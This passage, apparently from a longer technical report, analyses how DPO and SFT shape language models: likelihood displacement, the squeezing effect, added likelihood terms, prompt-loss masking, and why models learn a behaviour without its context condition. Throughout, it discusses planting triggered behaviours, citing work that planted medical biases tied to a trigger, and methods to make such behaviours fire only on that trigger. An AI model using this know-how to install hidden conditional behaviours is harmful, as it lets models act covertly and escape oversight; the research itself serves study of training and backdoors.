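Minimal pairs carry a risk that comes from the last step of the model's computation. The network turns the prompt and the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. Each token also has a list of the same length, called its output vector. The model computes a token's score by multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results.

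Suppose a model has three tokens and uses vectors of two numbers. The chosen token A has the output vector (1, 0), the rejected token B has (1, −1), and an unrelated token C has (0, 2). Training moves the hidden state from (1, 0) to (1, 1) and does not change the output vectors.

| | Score before | Score after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (chosen) | 1 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
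| B (rejected) | 1 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| C (unrelated) | 0 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.67 |

A's log-probability lead over B grows from 0 to 1, so with a beta of 0.1 the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.644. The loss improves even though A's probability has dropped by almost half and the model now usually writes C, a token that isn't in the preference pair.

The cause is the direction in which the hidden state moves. A and B separate fastest along A − B, which is (0, 1) because their first entries are equal and cancel. Moving the hidden state by (0, 1) leaves A's score unchanged, lowers B's by 1, and raises C's by 2, because C's output vector happens to point that way. A's probability rises at first, to about 0.425 after a tenth of the move, because B's probability falls faster than C's rises. If training continued to a hidden state of (1, 2), A would have a probability of 0.05 and C 0.95, while the loss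 would have fallen further, to 0.598.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named likelihood displacement and proved a general version of this result. For one-token completions, training pushes the chosen token's log-probability down harder the more its output vector aligns with the rejected token's, and the more the output vectors of other likely tokens align with the difference between the two. The tokens best aligned with this difference gain the most. The proof treats hidden states as directly trainable and assumes very small training steps. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if the probability goes to answers as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

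Their simplest experiments trained a model on a single prompt, which contained a statement for the model to agree or disagree with in one token. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. Much of the lost probability went to "Yes". When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the probability went notably to other spellings, such as "yes" in lower case. The harmful shifts occurred mainly when the chosen and rejected tokens had similar meanings. Earlier researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, the interaction of many examples, or the SFT that usually comes before DPO. Since it occurred with a single training prompt, displacement doesn't require interaction between examples, and it also occurred without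 the initial SFT.

For longer completions, Razin and colleagues derived a score from the model's hidden states:

CHES = ⟨S⁺, S⁻⟩ − ‖S⁺‖²

S⁺ is the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts the chosen completion's tokens, and S⁻ is the same sum for the rejected completion. The angle brackets stand for the multiply-and-add operation above. A higher score predicts more displacement. When they trained models on sets of 512 pairs from different parts of the CHES ranking, the chosen completions lost more log-probability in sets with higher scores and gained log-probability in the lowest-scoring sets.

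If two completions differ only in their last token, the model predicts every token from the same hidden states. S⁺ and S⁻ are then equal and the CHES score is exactly 0, the highest value possible when the two sums are equally large. By this measure, a minimal pair is among the riskier pairs of its length. In the same experiments, however, similar wording was a poor predictor of risk. When Razin and colleagues ranked pairs by the number of edits needed to turn one completion into the other, the chosen completions gained log-probability at almost every level of similarity. Length may be one reason, since the pairs with the highest CHES scores often had a longer rejected completion. The evidence that minimal pairs are risky is therefore good for one-token answers but only theoretical for longer ones.

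### When refusals become less likely

In a more practical experiment, Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make two instruction-tuned models refuse unsafe requests more often. For each request, they sampled two answers from the model and marked a refusal as preferred over an answer that complied. Both models already refused most requests, so over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals, and a reward model chose the preferred one. Training lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The models had learned to rank one refusal above another, but they assigned less probability to refusals overall.

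Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, after adjusting for length. DPO on these pairs raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the rate fell again when they kept more. A developer teaching a behaviour would make the equivalent mistake by pairing two completions that both show it. For example, if both completions are risotto recipes and the better-written one is preferred, training could make the model suggest risotto less often.

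Context-dependent data add another source of displacement. Razin and colleagues also analyse several training examples at once, and find that the chosen completion for one prompt can lose more probability when it is the rejected completion for another. The museum data have this structure, because "At 8 pm" is correct after one source and wrong after the other. The effect is smaller if the model represents the two prompts very differently, but matched prompts are almost identical by design.

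The average log-probability of chosen completions must fall if they are typical of the reference model's output. *MaPPO* (2025) traces this explanation to 2024 work by Rafailov and colleagues. It starts with models that have already been through SFT on the chosen completions, which therefore resemble the reference model's own output. Over text that the reference model generates, the average of log[p / p_ref] equals minus a KL divergence, so it can't be positive. Any change to the model must therefore lower the average log-probability of such text. But chosen completions need not be typical of the reference model. In the refusal experiment, they gained log-probability when Razin and colleagues replaced the model's own answers with ones from a varied set of other models.

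### Pushing down what is already unlikely

Long training runs can also lower the chosen completion's probability through what *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), following Ren and Sutherland, calls the squeezing effect. For example, at one position in the rejected completion, the next rejected token might have a probability of only 0.001, while three alternatives have 0.70, 0.20 and 0.099. Lowering the rejected token's probability reverses the SFT update, so it raises each alternative's score in proportion to its current probability. One large step changes the three probabilities to 0.80, 0.14 and 0.06. Because the rejected token had so little probability to redistribute, almost all of the top alternative's increase came from the other two. If the rejected token had started at 0.50, the same step would have raised the probabilities of all three alternatives.

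In the pair "At 8 pm" and "At 6 pm", these side effects cancelled because the pushes on "8" and "6" acted at the same position. Once two completions diverge, their tokens follow different text, so the side effects no longer cancel exactly. The remaining squeeze also affects similar text, including the chosen completion, because the model uses the same weights for all of it.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses this effect to explain why the chosen completion's probability eventually falls as DPO continues. Squeezing is strongest when the rejected completions are already very unlikely, as they are in the later stages. *Gradient-Gated DPO* reports results for Pythia-410M, a small open model trained on a public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. The log-probability of the rejected completions fell by 26.35 nats and that of the chosen ones by 11.90, so the margin grew by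 14.45 even though the chosen completions became about 150,000 times less likely. The log-probability of the model's top choice rose by 5.85.

In models that also take images, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) links squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected completions that the model was already unlikely to write. This problem can arise with rare planted behaviours, because the rejected completion in a counterfactual pair is the planted behaviour itself, and the base model may already give it almost no probability in that context. Such a pair is still useful for containing leakage once the behaviour starts to spread, but pushing down the rejected completion's probability before then mostly strengthens whatever the model already favours. *Gradient-Gated DPO* weakens this push only for rejected completions that have become very unlikely, because many others remain informative.

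### Adding a likelihood term

The common remedy for displacement is to add the SFT loss on the chosen completion to the DPO loss:

L = L_DPO + α × L_SFT

The coefficient α weights this added likelihood term. The push on the chosen completion becomes β × σ(−β × m) + α, while the push on the rejected one is unchanged. In the three-token example with β = 0.1, an α above about 0.04 turns the hidden state back from (1, 1), where C had become the most likely token.

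Whether α, the weight on the added SFT loss, is large depends on beta. With a beta of 0.1, DPO's gradient coefficient for the chosen completion starts at 0.05, so an α of 1 makes the SFT term twenty times as strong. The SFT term's share then grows, because DPO's coefficient shrinks as the margin increases while α stays constant. The effect of α also depends on whether developers sum or average the SFT loss over tokens. For a completion of 200 tokens, a weight of 1 on the average equals a weight of 0.005 on the sum, so weights from different papers are often not comparable.

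*Rethinking DPO* tested weights from 0.01 to 10 by calculating the loss for many combinations of chosen and rejected probabilities, with a beta of 0.1. At weights of 0.01 and 0.1, the loss was still lowest where the rejected probability was near zero, almost regardless of the chosen probability. A weight of 1 gave the intended pattern, and 10 pulled the model far from the reference. These calculations treat the two probabilities as independent, so they leave out the shared hidden state that causes the problem in the three-token example. A much smaller weight was enough in that example.

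Results from trained models are mixed. In a run of 100 epochs on a small sample of UltraFeedback, *Rethinking DPO* found that a weight of 1 stopped the chosen completions from losing probability, but pushed their probability towards 100% and moved the model far from its reference. On an instruction-following test, the added term raised the score from 25.25 to 25.95 for a model with half a billion parameters and from 72.73 to 73.53 for one with 7 billion. On mathematics problems, it lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 27.45% to 26.91%. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

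In other experiments, the SFT term did more harm. Pang and colleagues found that it cut Llama-3-8B's length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.37% to 4.25%, close to the starting model's 3.73%. This fits their finding that UltraFeedback's chosen completions are poor SFT targets. Yu and colleagues found that the term worsened results in most domains, and they set its weight to zero in their main runs. It did help with counting, where the base model tended to give the total before counting. In the refusal experiment, it prevented the collapse but raised refusal rates less than filtering the pairs did. The term seems most useful when the chosen completion is worth imitating in full and the base model rarely produces anything like it, which is often true of a planted behaviour. The reason to use a small weight is that it can keep the chosen completion's probability from falling without letting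 imitation dominate training.

Other remedies limit the damage without always pushing up the chosen completion's probability. DPO-Positive adds a penalty only when that probability falls below its reference value. *Rethinking DPO* proposes Bounded DPO, which replaces the rejected completion's probability in the loss with a blend of the trained model's and the reference model's probabilities. This limits how much the loss can fall by driving the rejected completion's probability towards zero. When training on a single pair with an equal blend, the chosen completion's probability cannot drop below half its reference value as long as the loss falls at every step. Bounded DPO scored 27.15 and 74.28 on the same instruction-following test, somewhat higher than the scores from adding the likelihood term.

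Pang and colleagues used different losses for different pairs. They used DPO on pairs with clearly different ratings, then SFT on the chosen completions of the 7,387 pairs with the closest ratings. Llama-3-8B's corrected AlpacaEval score rose to 14.42%, but the model did worse than with plain DPO on Arena-Hard, another test with a judge model. When they moved about half of the dataset to SFT, the AlpacaEval score fell to 3.80%.

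DPO with an added likelihood term trains the model both to imitate the chosen completion, as SFT does, and to prefer it to the rejected one. The rejected completions may explain any improvement over SFT, and the imitation may explain any improvement over plain DPO. Wang and colleagues, who planted the medical biases, therefore also trained models without the likelihood term.

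## What part do prompt tokens play in each loss?

SFT with prompt masking can still teach a model about its prompts, including how to respond to a trigger, even though the prompt's tokens are excluded from the loss. The model still processes every masked token, and the loss on the completion changes the weights that it uses to process them.

For chat data, *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual rule that the loss counts only the tokens between the marker that opens an assistant's turn and the marker that opens the user's next turn. In a longer conversation, each answer is a target and then becomes part of the unscored context for the next answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard reasons for masking the prompt: the model is meant to answer questions, not predict them, so scoring the prompt wastes part of the gradient and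 can lead the model to memorise prompts.

### How a model learns from tokens that the loss leaves out

Suppose a tiny model chooses between "At 8 pm" and "I can't confirm that", and its log-odds for "At 8 pm" are

b + w × s

The prompt determines s, which is +1 if the source is the museum's website and −1 if it is the forum comment. The weight b makes "At 8 pm" more or less likely regardless of the source, and w controls how much the source affects the answer. Both weights start at zero, so each answer initially has a probability of 50% after either source.

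The model now takes one SFT step on a triggered and a counterfactual example together, with the prompts masked and a learning rate of 1. The triggered example pushes the log-odds up by 0.5, which adds 0.5 to both b and w. The counterfactual example pushes the log-odds down by 0.5, which subtracts 0.5 from b but adds another 0.5 to w, because s is negative. After the step, b is 0 and w is 1, so r is 73% and r_c is 27%. The source has started to control the answer, even though the loss did not include the probability of any prompt token.

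In a real model, thousands of numbers replace s, and training also changes how the model computes them from the prompt. The medical biases show that this works in practice. Wang and colleagues masked the prompts in both SFT and DPO when they planted these biases, and 163 of their models still met the thresholds for both r and r_c.

*Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics* (2026) separates reading a token from learning to write it. Pause tokens are contentless tokens that developers insert into an answer. They change the context from which the model predicts the ordinary words, but the model learns to write them only if the loss includes them. The same distinction applies to a trigger in a prompt.

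Masking the prompt doesn't keep its probability from changing either. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, compared models before and after SFT with masked prompts. The training examples' prompts became less likely, while the responses kept roughly the same probability in most of the models. The likely reason is that the same weights predict both prompt and response tokens, so training on the responses also changes the prompt's probability.

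### Why the prompt cancels in DPO

The log-probability of a whole sequence is the prompt's log-probability plus the completion's, given the prompt:

log p(x, y) = log p(x) + log p(y | x)

SFT can include the first term or drop it. In DPO it makes no difference, as this example shows:

| | Model in training | Reference model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | −40 | −42 | 2 |
| Chosen completion | −12 | −15 | 3 |
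| Rejected completion | −10 | −9 | −1 |
| Prompt and chosen completion | −52 | −57 | 5 |
| Prompt and rejected completion | −50 | −51 | 1 |

The SFT loss on the chosen completion is 12 with the prompt masked and 52 without masking, so the prompt accounts for more than three-quarters of the unmasked loss. The DPO margin is 4 whether it is computed on the completions alone (3 − (−1)) or on the whole sequences (5 − 1), because the prompt adds 2 to both terms and the subtraction removes it. The prompt's gradient also cancels, so standard DPO gives the same update with or without a prompt mask.

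DPO still learns from the prompt, because both remaining terms depend on it. In the tiny model above, a DPO step with a beta of 0.1 leaves b at 0 and raises w by 0.1, which is a tenth of the SFT step, in the same direction.

Whether the prompt cancels depends on the exact form of the loss. An added likelihood term involves only the chosen completion, so the prompt does not cancel, and developers again have to decide whether to mask it. SimPO averages log-probabilities over the completion's tokens. If a program included the prompt in that average by mistake, a 20-token prompt with a total log-probability of −40 would contribute −1.54 to the average for a 6-token completion and −1.67 for a 4-token one, which would favour the longer completion.

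The two completions must also share a prompt. Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, had people and a language model compare answers to different instructions, such as a correct list of fruit and a reply that ignored its question. Their method, joint preference optimisation, puts the probabilities of whole sequences into the DPO formula. Suppose the rejected completion in the table had followed a second prompt whose log-probability was −55 in the model and −54 in the reference. The second sequence's gain would be −2 and the margin would be 7. The completions account for 4 of this, and the other 3 comes from the first prompt becoming more likely and the second less likely.

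Bansal and colleagues describe the prompt terms as a correction factor and show that their loss reduces to DPO when the prompts are identical. A Mistral-7B model trained with their loss beat one trained with DPO by 5.2 points on summarisation and 3.3 on dialogue. But the first model also learned from comparisons that DPO can't use, so we can't tell from these results what the prompt terms contributed.

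If a loss for training a triggered behaviour scored prompt tokens, the model could reduce it without learning the behaviour. In a pair that compares the website prompt with the forum prompt, for example, it could make the website prompt more likely without changing how it answers either. A loss that compares completions under two contexts can avoid this by scoring only p(y | x), the probability of the completion given the prompt.

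### Does scoring the prompt improve SFT?

In SFT, developers can also choose something between masking the prompt and scoring it in full:

L = −λ × log p(x) − log p(y | x)

Here λ is the prompt loss weight. A value of 0 masks the prompt, and a value of 1 weights it the same as the response, as in pretraining. OpenAI's fine-tuning service offered this setting, with a default of 0.01, until January 2024.

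Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, tested ten values of λ on two 7-billion-parameter Llama models. They found no significant effect on two datasets whose completions were several times as long as their prompts. On a third dataset, where prompts averaged 179 tokens and completions 15, performance rose with λ and then fell, with an estimated best value of 0.24. Even at that value, prompt tokens make up about three-quarters of the total weight in the loss, because they outnumber completion tokens by twelve to one.

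The best value of λ also varied by test. Tuning it gained less than 2 points on the multiple-choice and short-answer tests, but about 20 points on two tests that call for long answers, where the best values were close to 1. Part of the reason may be that a model trained on 15-token completions learns to be brief, while the prompts expose it to longer text. The models' answers generally became longer as λ increased.

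OpenAI's documentation suggested that the prompt loss weight, λ, could stabilise training on short completions, but Huerta-Enochian and Ko found that small values made the loss more erratic. They attribute the weight's benefit to regularisation, limiting how closely a model fits its training data. Small values of λ kept the model's weights closer to their starting point, and values above about 0.1 reduced memorisation of the completions. They ran each configuration with only one seed.

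In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied the case where λ is 1, which they call instruction modelling, leaving only the fixed tokens of the chat template out of the loss. On a dataset with long instructions and brief outputs, instruction modelling raised Llama-2-7B's win rate on the first version of AlpacaEval from 4.42% to 9.78%. On LIMA, a set of about 1,000 carefully chosen examples with long answers, the win rate barely changed, from 33.06% to 32.94%. In a separate test with a fixed ratio of instruction length to output length, the benefit was larger with fewer training examples.

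Much of the improvement on standard tests came from avoiding damage that fine-tuning would otherwise have done. After training on about 3,000 examples, the model averaged 46.58 over 18 tasks with masked prompts and 48.95 with scored ones, compared with 49.32 before training. The losses on LIMA also suggest that scoring prompts reduced overfitting. It raised the average loss on the training outputs from 1.37 to 1.45 but lowered the loss on outputs from another dataset from 1.32 to 1.17. A KL penalty also protected the standard scores, but it almost eliminated the model's ability to follow instructions. With 9,000 training examples, it cut the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 2.28% to 0.04%.

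In the largest study, Chatterjee and colleagues trained 525 models using separate loss weights for the prompt and the response, a method they call weighted instruction tuning. They varied each weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 and tried all 35 usable combinations on five models and three datasets. The conventional setting, with a prompt weight of 0 and a response weight of 1, did not have the best average score for any of the 15 pairs of model and dataset. The best setting beat it by an average of 6.55% in relative terms.

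This is weaker evidence against masking than it seems. If all 35 settings were equally good, any one of them would still win none of the 15 contests about 65% of the time by chance. Chatterjee and colleagues also chose the best setting on the same tests they used to measure its gain, which inflates the gain. Six of the 15 gains were above 10% and the other nine were below 5%.

For Mistral-7B on the largest dataset, the best setting had a prompt weight of zero. Its loss was therefore the conventional loss multiplied by a constant, which can act at most like a change of learning rate, yet its average score was a full point higher than the conventional loss's. Only 5 of the 35 settings masked the prompt in this way, but one of them was best in 32 of the 75 individual test cases, about three times as often as expected by chance.

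The large gains still need an explanation, but some of the benefit survived further training. When Chatterjee and colleagues ran DPO on the SFT models, the setting that had been best before DPO still outperformed the conventional one by 2.44%. So a prompt weight used during SFT can affect the final model even though DPO's loss has no prompt term.

Ogundepo, Oladipo and colleagues made the cleanest comparison of masking alone in *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025). They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice on the same 30,000 synthetic mathematics problems in nine languages, then tested both models on 250 questions in each of seven languages.

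| Language | Accuracy with prompt scored | Accuracy with prompt masked |
|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 25.6% | 19.6% |
| Igbo | 22.0% | 23.6% |
| Hausa | 32.4% | 32.8% |
| Swahili | 54.4% | 50.8% |
| Zulu | 24.0% | 21.6% |
| English | 65.6% | 69.2% |
| French | 51.6% | 53.2% |
| Average | 39.4% | 38.7% |

Ogundepo and colleagues suggest that scoring the prompt helps a model learn languages that were scarce in its original training. The drops in English and French fit this idea, but we would also expect gains in Igbo and Hausa, and the table shows none. The model trained with scored prompts leads by 12 answers out of 1,750 overall and by 15 in Yoruba, so without Yoruba the model with masked prompts would be three answers ahead.

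### Why the results differ

The probability of a full sequence is the product of a prompt term, p(x), and a completion term, p(y | x). A trigger's effect on behaviour lies entirely in p(y | x), and a model with unlimited flexibility could fit that term equally well whatever it learned about p(x). Including prompt tokens in the loss can therefore change the trigger's effect only indirectly, through the weights that both terms share. The size of the change depends on the data and on the model's state before fine-tuning.

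Short completions and small datasets are easy to memorise, and prompts then supply most of the remaining text to learn from. Long completions provide plenty of text themselves. Prompt and completion lengths vary greatly between datasets. *How Far Can Camels Go?* reports that in Flan V2, a collection of converted language tasks, prompts average 356 tokens and completions 31. In ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, prompts average 71 tokens and completions 358.

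Chatterjee and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with higher prompt weights working better on datasets whose completions were longer relative to their prompts. But their rank correlation of 0.5 came from only three datasets. With so few, a correlation of at least 0.5 would occur by chance half the time, so the result is only weak evidence against the two earlier studies.

Studies also differ in how they combine the losses from individual tokens. Chatterjee and colleagues divide the total loss by the number of tokens with a non-zero weight. With 100 prompt tokens and 25 response tokens, raising the prompt weight from 0 to 0.2 changes the divisor from 25 to 125, so each response token counts a fifth as much. This could reduce overfitting even if the model learned nothing useful from the prompts. Ogundepo and colleagues sum the loss instead, so the prompt weight doesn't affect how much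 each response token counts.

### Learning to write the trigger

Data for context-dependent behaviour often pair a long prompt, such as a whole document or medical case, with a single answer. The 2024 studies support scoring prompt tokens for data of this shape, but the benefits they report concern general ability. None of them measured whether a behaviour followed its trigger.

Chatterjee and colleagues ran the closest test, which measures how much models react to changes in a prompt's spelling, wording or format that don't affect its meaning. Models trained with masked prompts were the least sensitive in only 1 of 15 cases, and lower response weights consistently reduced sensitivity. A model should ignore a spelling mistake but still respond when the context changes from a website to a forum comment. The test can't show whether the less sensitive models still do so, because it includes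 no changes that should alter the answer.

Including prompt tokens in the loss also trains the model to write prompts, including their triggers. In the museum data, unmasked SFT would make the model more likely to produce the phrase "From the museum's website" itself. This is harmless while users and search software write all the prompts. But if the model wrote the phrase in its own answer, it could then treat a closing time it had invented as coming from a reliable source.

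The closest evidence that models reproduce prompts that are included in the loss comes from speech synthesis. *BanglaBox* (2026) adapts a text-to-speech model to Bangla, using a recording of a speaker as the prompt. In a control run without the prompt mask, the model began to repeat the first 1.5 to 2 seconds of the recording before speaking the requested text. The repetition had appeared by step 1,500, and a measure of similarity to the speaker's voice fell from 0.627 to 0.51. The run with the mask never showed the problem. A text model may behave differently, especially if its chat template clearly marks where the answer begins.

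The risk is greater when the model writes a search query partway through its work, the software inserts a retrieved passage, and the model continues. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, says developers must mask every token the model didn't write, or they will train it to predict the search engine's output as if it were the model's own choice. This argument is strong in reinforcement learning, where it makes little sense to reward a model for an action it didn't take. It is weaker for SFT, because a model's original training consists of predicting other people's text, and the studies above show that some further practice can help. But a model that has learned to write search results may invent one instead of waiting for the software.

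No published experiment seems to have trained the same triggered behaviour with and without loss on the prompt and then compared r and r_c. Wang and colleagues masked the prompt throughout and their models still learned a condition, but their results don't show whether loss on the prompt would have sharpened or blurred it. Until someone tests this, masking is the safer default for this kind of training, because it has been enough to teach a condition and gives the model no direct practice in writing triggers.

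Masking also makes SFT easier to compare with other training. *MathShikkha* (2026), which compares two kinds of SFT target for mathematics problems, uses the same mask in both conditions because a difference in masking would confound the result. Masking matters for comparisons with DPO for the same reason. The DPO loss has no prompt term, so SFT without prompt masking differs from DPO both in how it treats completions and in training the model to predict prompts.

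## Why can a model learn the behaviour but not its condition?

If the training data show a behaviour only on triggered prompts, a model can fit them perfectly by showing the behaviour everywhere. Suppose that a model chooses between answers A and B, and that its log-odds for A are

u + v × s

where s is 1 with the trigger and 0 without it. The weight u makes A more likely on every prompt, while v makes it more likely only when the trigger is present. Both weights start at zero, so A has a probability of 50% on every prompt. Learning the condition means raising v without also raising u.

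SFT on triggered prompts alone raises both weights by the same amount at every update, because they count equally towards the log-odds when the trigger is present (s = 1). By the time the model gives A 98% of the time with the trigger, the log-odds are 3.89 and each weight is about 1.95. Without the trigger, only u counts, and the model still gives A 88% of the time.

Leakage depends on how much the two prompts have in common inside the model. If the forum comment set s to −1 instead of 0 in the earlier model of the museum question, the two weights would cancel on counterfactual prompts, and r_c would stay at 50%. But if nine weights acted like u and only one like v, the same training would give an r of 98% and an r_c of 97%. Matched prompts share almost all their text, so a real model may well be closer to the last case.

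Counterfactual examples, which lack the trigger and have B as the right answer, fix the problem. They lower u but do not change v, because s is 0 in these examples. Training can then reach weights such as u = −4 and v = 8, where the model gives A 98% of the time with the trigger and 2% of the time without it.

This can take a while if counterfactual examples are scarce. With three triggered examples for each counterfactual one, as in the medical-bias data of Wang, Bau and Wallace, u rises before it falls. In the two-weight model, r_c climbs to about 60% before it starts to drop, by which time r has reached 80%. A run that stops early could therefore leak even though its data include counterfactual examples that would have stopped the leak with more training.

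### Why a different loss is not enough

DPO has the same problem. Suppose that A and B are the only possible answers and that the reference model gives each of them a probability of 50%. The reference gap is then zero, so the margin is simply u + v × s, and the losses on a triggered example are:

- SFT: −log σ(u + v × s)
- DPO: −log σ(β × (u + v × s))

DPO on triggered pairs alone also raises u and v equally, so r_c is again 88% when r is 98%. Beta affects the size of the updates and how fast they shrink, but not how they are split between u and v. Naming B as the rejected answer adds no information here, because making A more likely already makes B less likely.

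SFT and DPO could leak the behaviour into other contexts to different extents when there are many possible answers and the reference model gives them unequal probabilities. But neither loss compares the model's behaviour in one context with its behaviour in another. If the same completion is better in every training example, the model can achieve a low loss with either method by learning an unconditional preference, which favours that completion regardless of the context that should determine the choice.

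### Preference training without the images

An early demonstration of this problem came from models that take images as well as text. Developers use DPO to stop these models from hallucinating, which here means describing things the image doesn't show. The image is the context, and the chosen answer should be better because it fits the image. In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open model, on 10,000 preference pairs about images. They then repeated the training with every image removed. On MMHalBench, a set of questions about images that GPT-4 scores from 0 to 6, the model trained without images scored as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better.

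The result suggests that DPO had mostly taught the model which kinds of wording to prefer. The trained model may still have used images, drawing on what it had learned about them before DPO. The data may also be partly responsible. If the chosen answers in these pairs were more cautious or better written than the rejected ones, a model could learn something useful from them without any image.

As a remedy, Wang, Zhou and colleagues add a loss that keeps the answer fixed and changes the image:

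L_image = −log σ(β × {log[p(y⁺ | i, q) / p_ref(y⁺ | i, q)] − log[p(y⁺ | i′, q) / p_ref(y⁺ | i′, q)]})

Here q is the question, i is the original image and i′ is a random crop of less than 20% of it. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains more probability with the original image than with the crop. Making the answer more likely regardless of the image raises both terms, so it doesn't reduce the loss. In the two-weight model, the first step on this loss raises v and leaves u at zero.

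Their full method, mDPO, combines ordinary DPO with this loss and a third, called an anchor, which penalises the model if the chosen answer becomes less likely than it is under the reference model. The table shows scores on MMHalBench and the share of answers that contain a hallucinated object on Object HalBench, a test of image descriptions.

| Training | Bunny-3B, score | Bunny-3B, hallucinated | LLaVA-7B, score | LLaVA-7B, hallucinated |
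|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 43.0% | 2.19 | 54.7% |
| DPO | 2.28 | 44.3% | 2.14 | 49.0% |
| mDPO | 2.96 | 27.0% | 2.39 | 35.7% |

The image loss contributed more than the anchor. On Bunny, adding only the image loss to DPO reduced the hallucination rate from 44.3% to 34.3%, while adding only the anchor reduced it to 40.3%. About half of the gain in Bunny's overall score came from one of the eight question types, adversarial questions, which assume something false about the image. DPO scored 1.50 on these and mDPO scored 4.17. The image loss should help with such questions, although MMHalBench has only a dozen questions of each type.

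Some of the improvement may come from the model describing less of each image. On AMBER, another hallucination test, Bunny's descriptions covered 74.1% of the objects in the image after DPO and 67.4% after mDPO. The share of descriptions with a hallucination fell much further, from 58.9% to 37.7%, so shorter or more careful descriptions probably don't explain the whole effect.

The choice of the worse image also mattered. When an unrelated image replaced the crop, Bunny's hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 40.7%, not much better than with plain DPO. A model can reject an unrelated image by its general subject alone, whereas a crop keeps the subject and removes details. Matched counterfactual prompts have the same advantage.

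mDPO needs no new answers or annotations, because software makes the crops, although training has to score each chosen answer with a second image. However, the image loss says nothing about what the model should answer when it sees the crop. For a triggered behaviour, it would make the behaviour less likely without the trigger but wouldn't teach the model what to do instead.

### Measuring how much the context contributes

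Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, propose a way to measure this problem directly. Their pairs each contain an image, a question, a caption that accurately describes part of the image, an accurate answer and a hallucinated one. They calculate the margin of each pair twice, once with the full prompt x and once with a prompt x′ that lacks the caption. The contextual preference gain (CPG) is the difference after scaling by beta:

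CPG = β × m(x) − β × m(x′)

In the two-weight model with an even reference, this quantity is β × ((u + v) − u) = β × v. The subtraction removes the unconditional part of the preference, u, and leaves the part that depends on context, v.

Ko and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-Instruct-2B on about 12,000 of these pairs, separately with DPO, SimPO and R-DPO, a version of DPO that corrects for length. Under all three methods, CPG values on 2,000 of the training pairs clustered tightly around zero. During DPO training, CPG stayed near zero or below. They point out that the DPO loss can fall to zero without any contribution from the caption, because a large u is enough.

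A model with a CPG of zero may still use the caption, because the margin measures change from the reference. For example, the reference might favour the accurate answer by 1 nat without the caption and by 4 nats with it. If training adds 10 nats to both preferences, CPG is zero, but the caption still moves the model's preference by 3 nats. So DPO hadn't taught these models to rely more on captions, but they may have used captions as much as before. CPG also includes a factor of beta, so when beta is 0.1, a difference of 1 nat gives a CPG of only 0.1.

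Their remedy, context-calibrated DPO, combines three losses:

L = L_DPO(x) + λ_c × [−log σ(CPG)] + λ_u × L_DPO(x′)

The first loss is ordinary DPO with the caption. The second, the contrast term, rewards a larger CPG. The third is DPO without the caption, which keeps the model preferring the accurate answer there too. Without this third loss, the model could increase CPG by learning to prefer the hallucinated answer whenever the caption is missing. In the two-weight model, the first loss raises both weights, the second raises only v, and the third raises only u.

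The table shows how often answers on Object HalBench contained a hallucination when Ko and colleagues trained with different combinations of these losses.

| Losses | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with caption | 5.9% | 2.5% |
| DPO with caption + contrast term | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| DPO with caption + DPO without caption | 7.1% | 3.3% |
| All three | 4.8% | 1.6% |

The contrast term, the part that rewards use of the context, did not help on its own. It left LLaVA's rate unchanged and raised Qwen's. Only the full combination beat DPO, and the absolute difference was small. On a test of 300 images, the size that Wang, Zhou and colleagues used, the difference between 2.5% and 1.6% would be about three answers. Ko and colleagues also chose the weights λ_c and λ_u partly from results on the same test, which favours their method. When they lowered λ_c to 0.1, both models did worse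 than with DPO alone, at 7.4% and 4.1%.

The advantage was larger when captions were unreliable during training. With captions randomly masked half the time, Qwen hallucinated in 13.0% of answers after DPO and 8.4% after the three-part loss. The combination also lowered the rate for the other two methods, from 3.9% to 3.3% for SimPO and from 3.4% to 1.7% for R-DPO.

Across the models compared, a higher CPG went with fewer hallucinations. But adding captions to the training prompts reduced hallucinations far more than changing the loss. LLaVA's hallucination rate was 27.4% after DPO without captions and 5.9% after DPO with them, even though the model trained with captions had a CPG near zero. So captions can improve training without making the learned preference depend on them, and a low hallucination rate is weak evidence that a model has learned a condition.

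Context-calibrated DPO uses existing pairs, 8,600 for LLaVA and 12,000 for Qwen, and removing a caption is trivial. Training has to score both answers in both contexts, which roughly doubles the computation. The method suits cases where the context adds support for an answer that is right even without it. It would be wrong for the museum question, because its third loss would train the model to say "At 8 pm" when the source is the forum comment. The chosen and rejected answers have to be swapped for that source.

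### Pairs that reverse with the context

When every pair appears in two contexts with its preference reversed, an unconditional preference no longer lowers the loss. Suppose that a model ignores the context, so that its scaled margin for A over B has the same value d in both. Its average DPO loss is

½ × [−log σ(d) − log σ(−d)]

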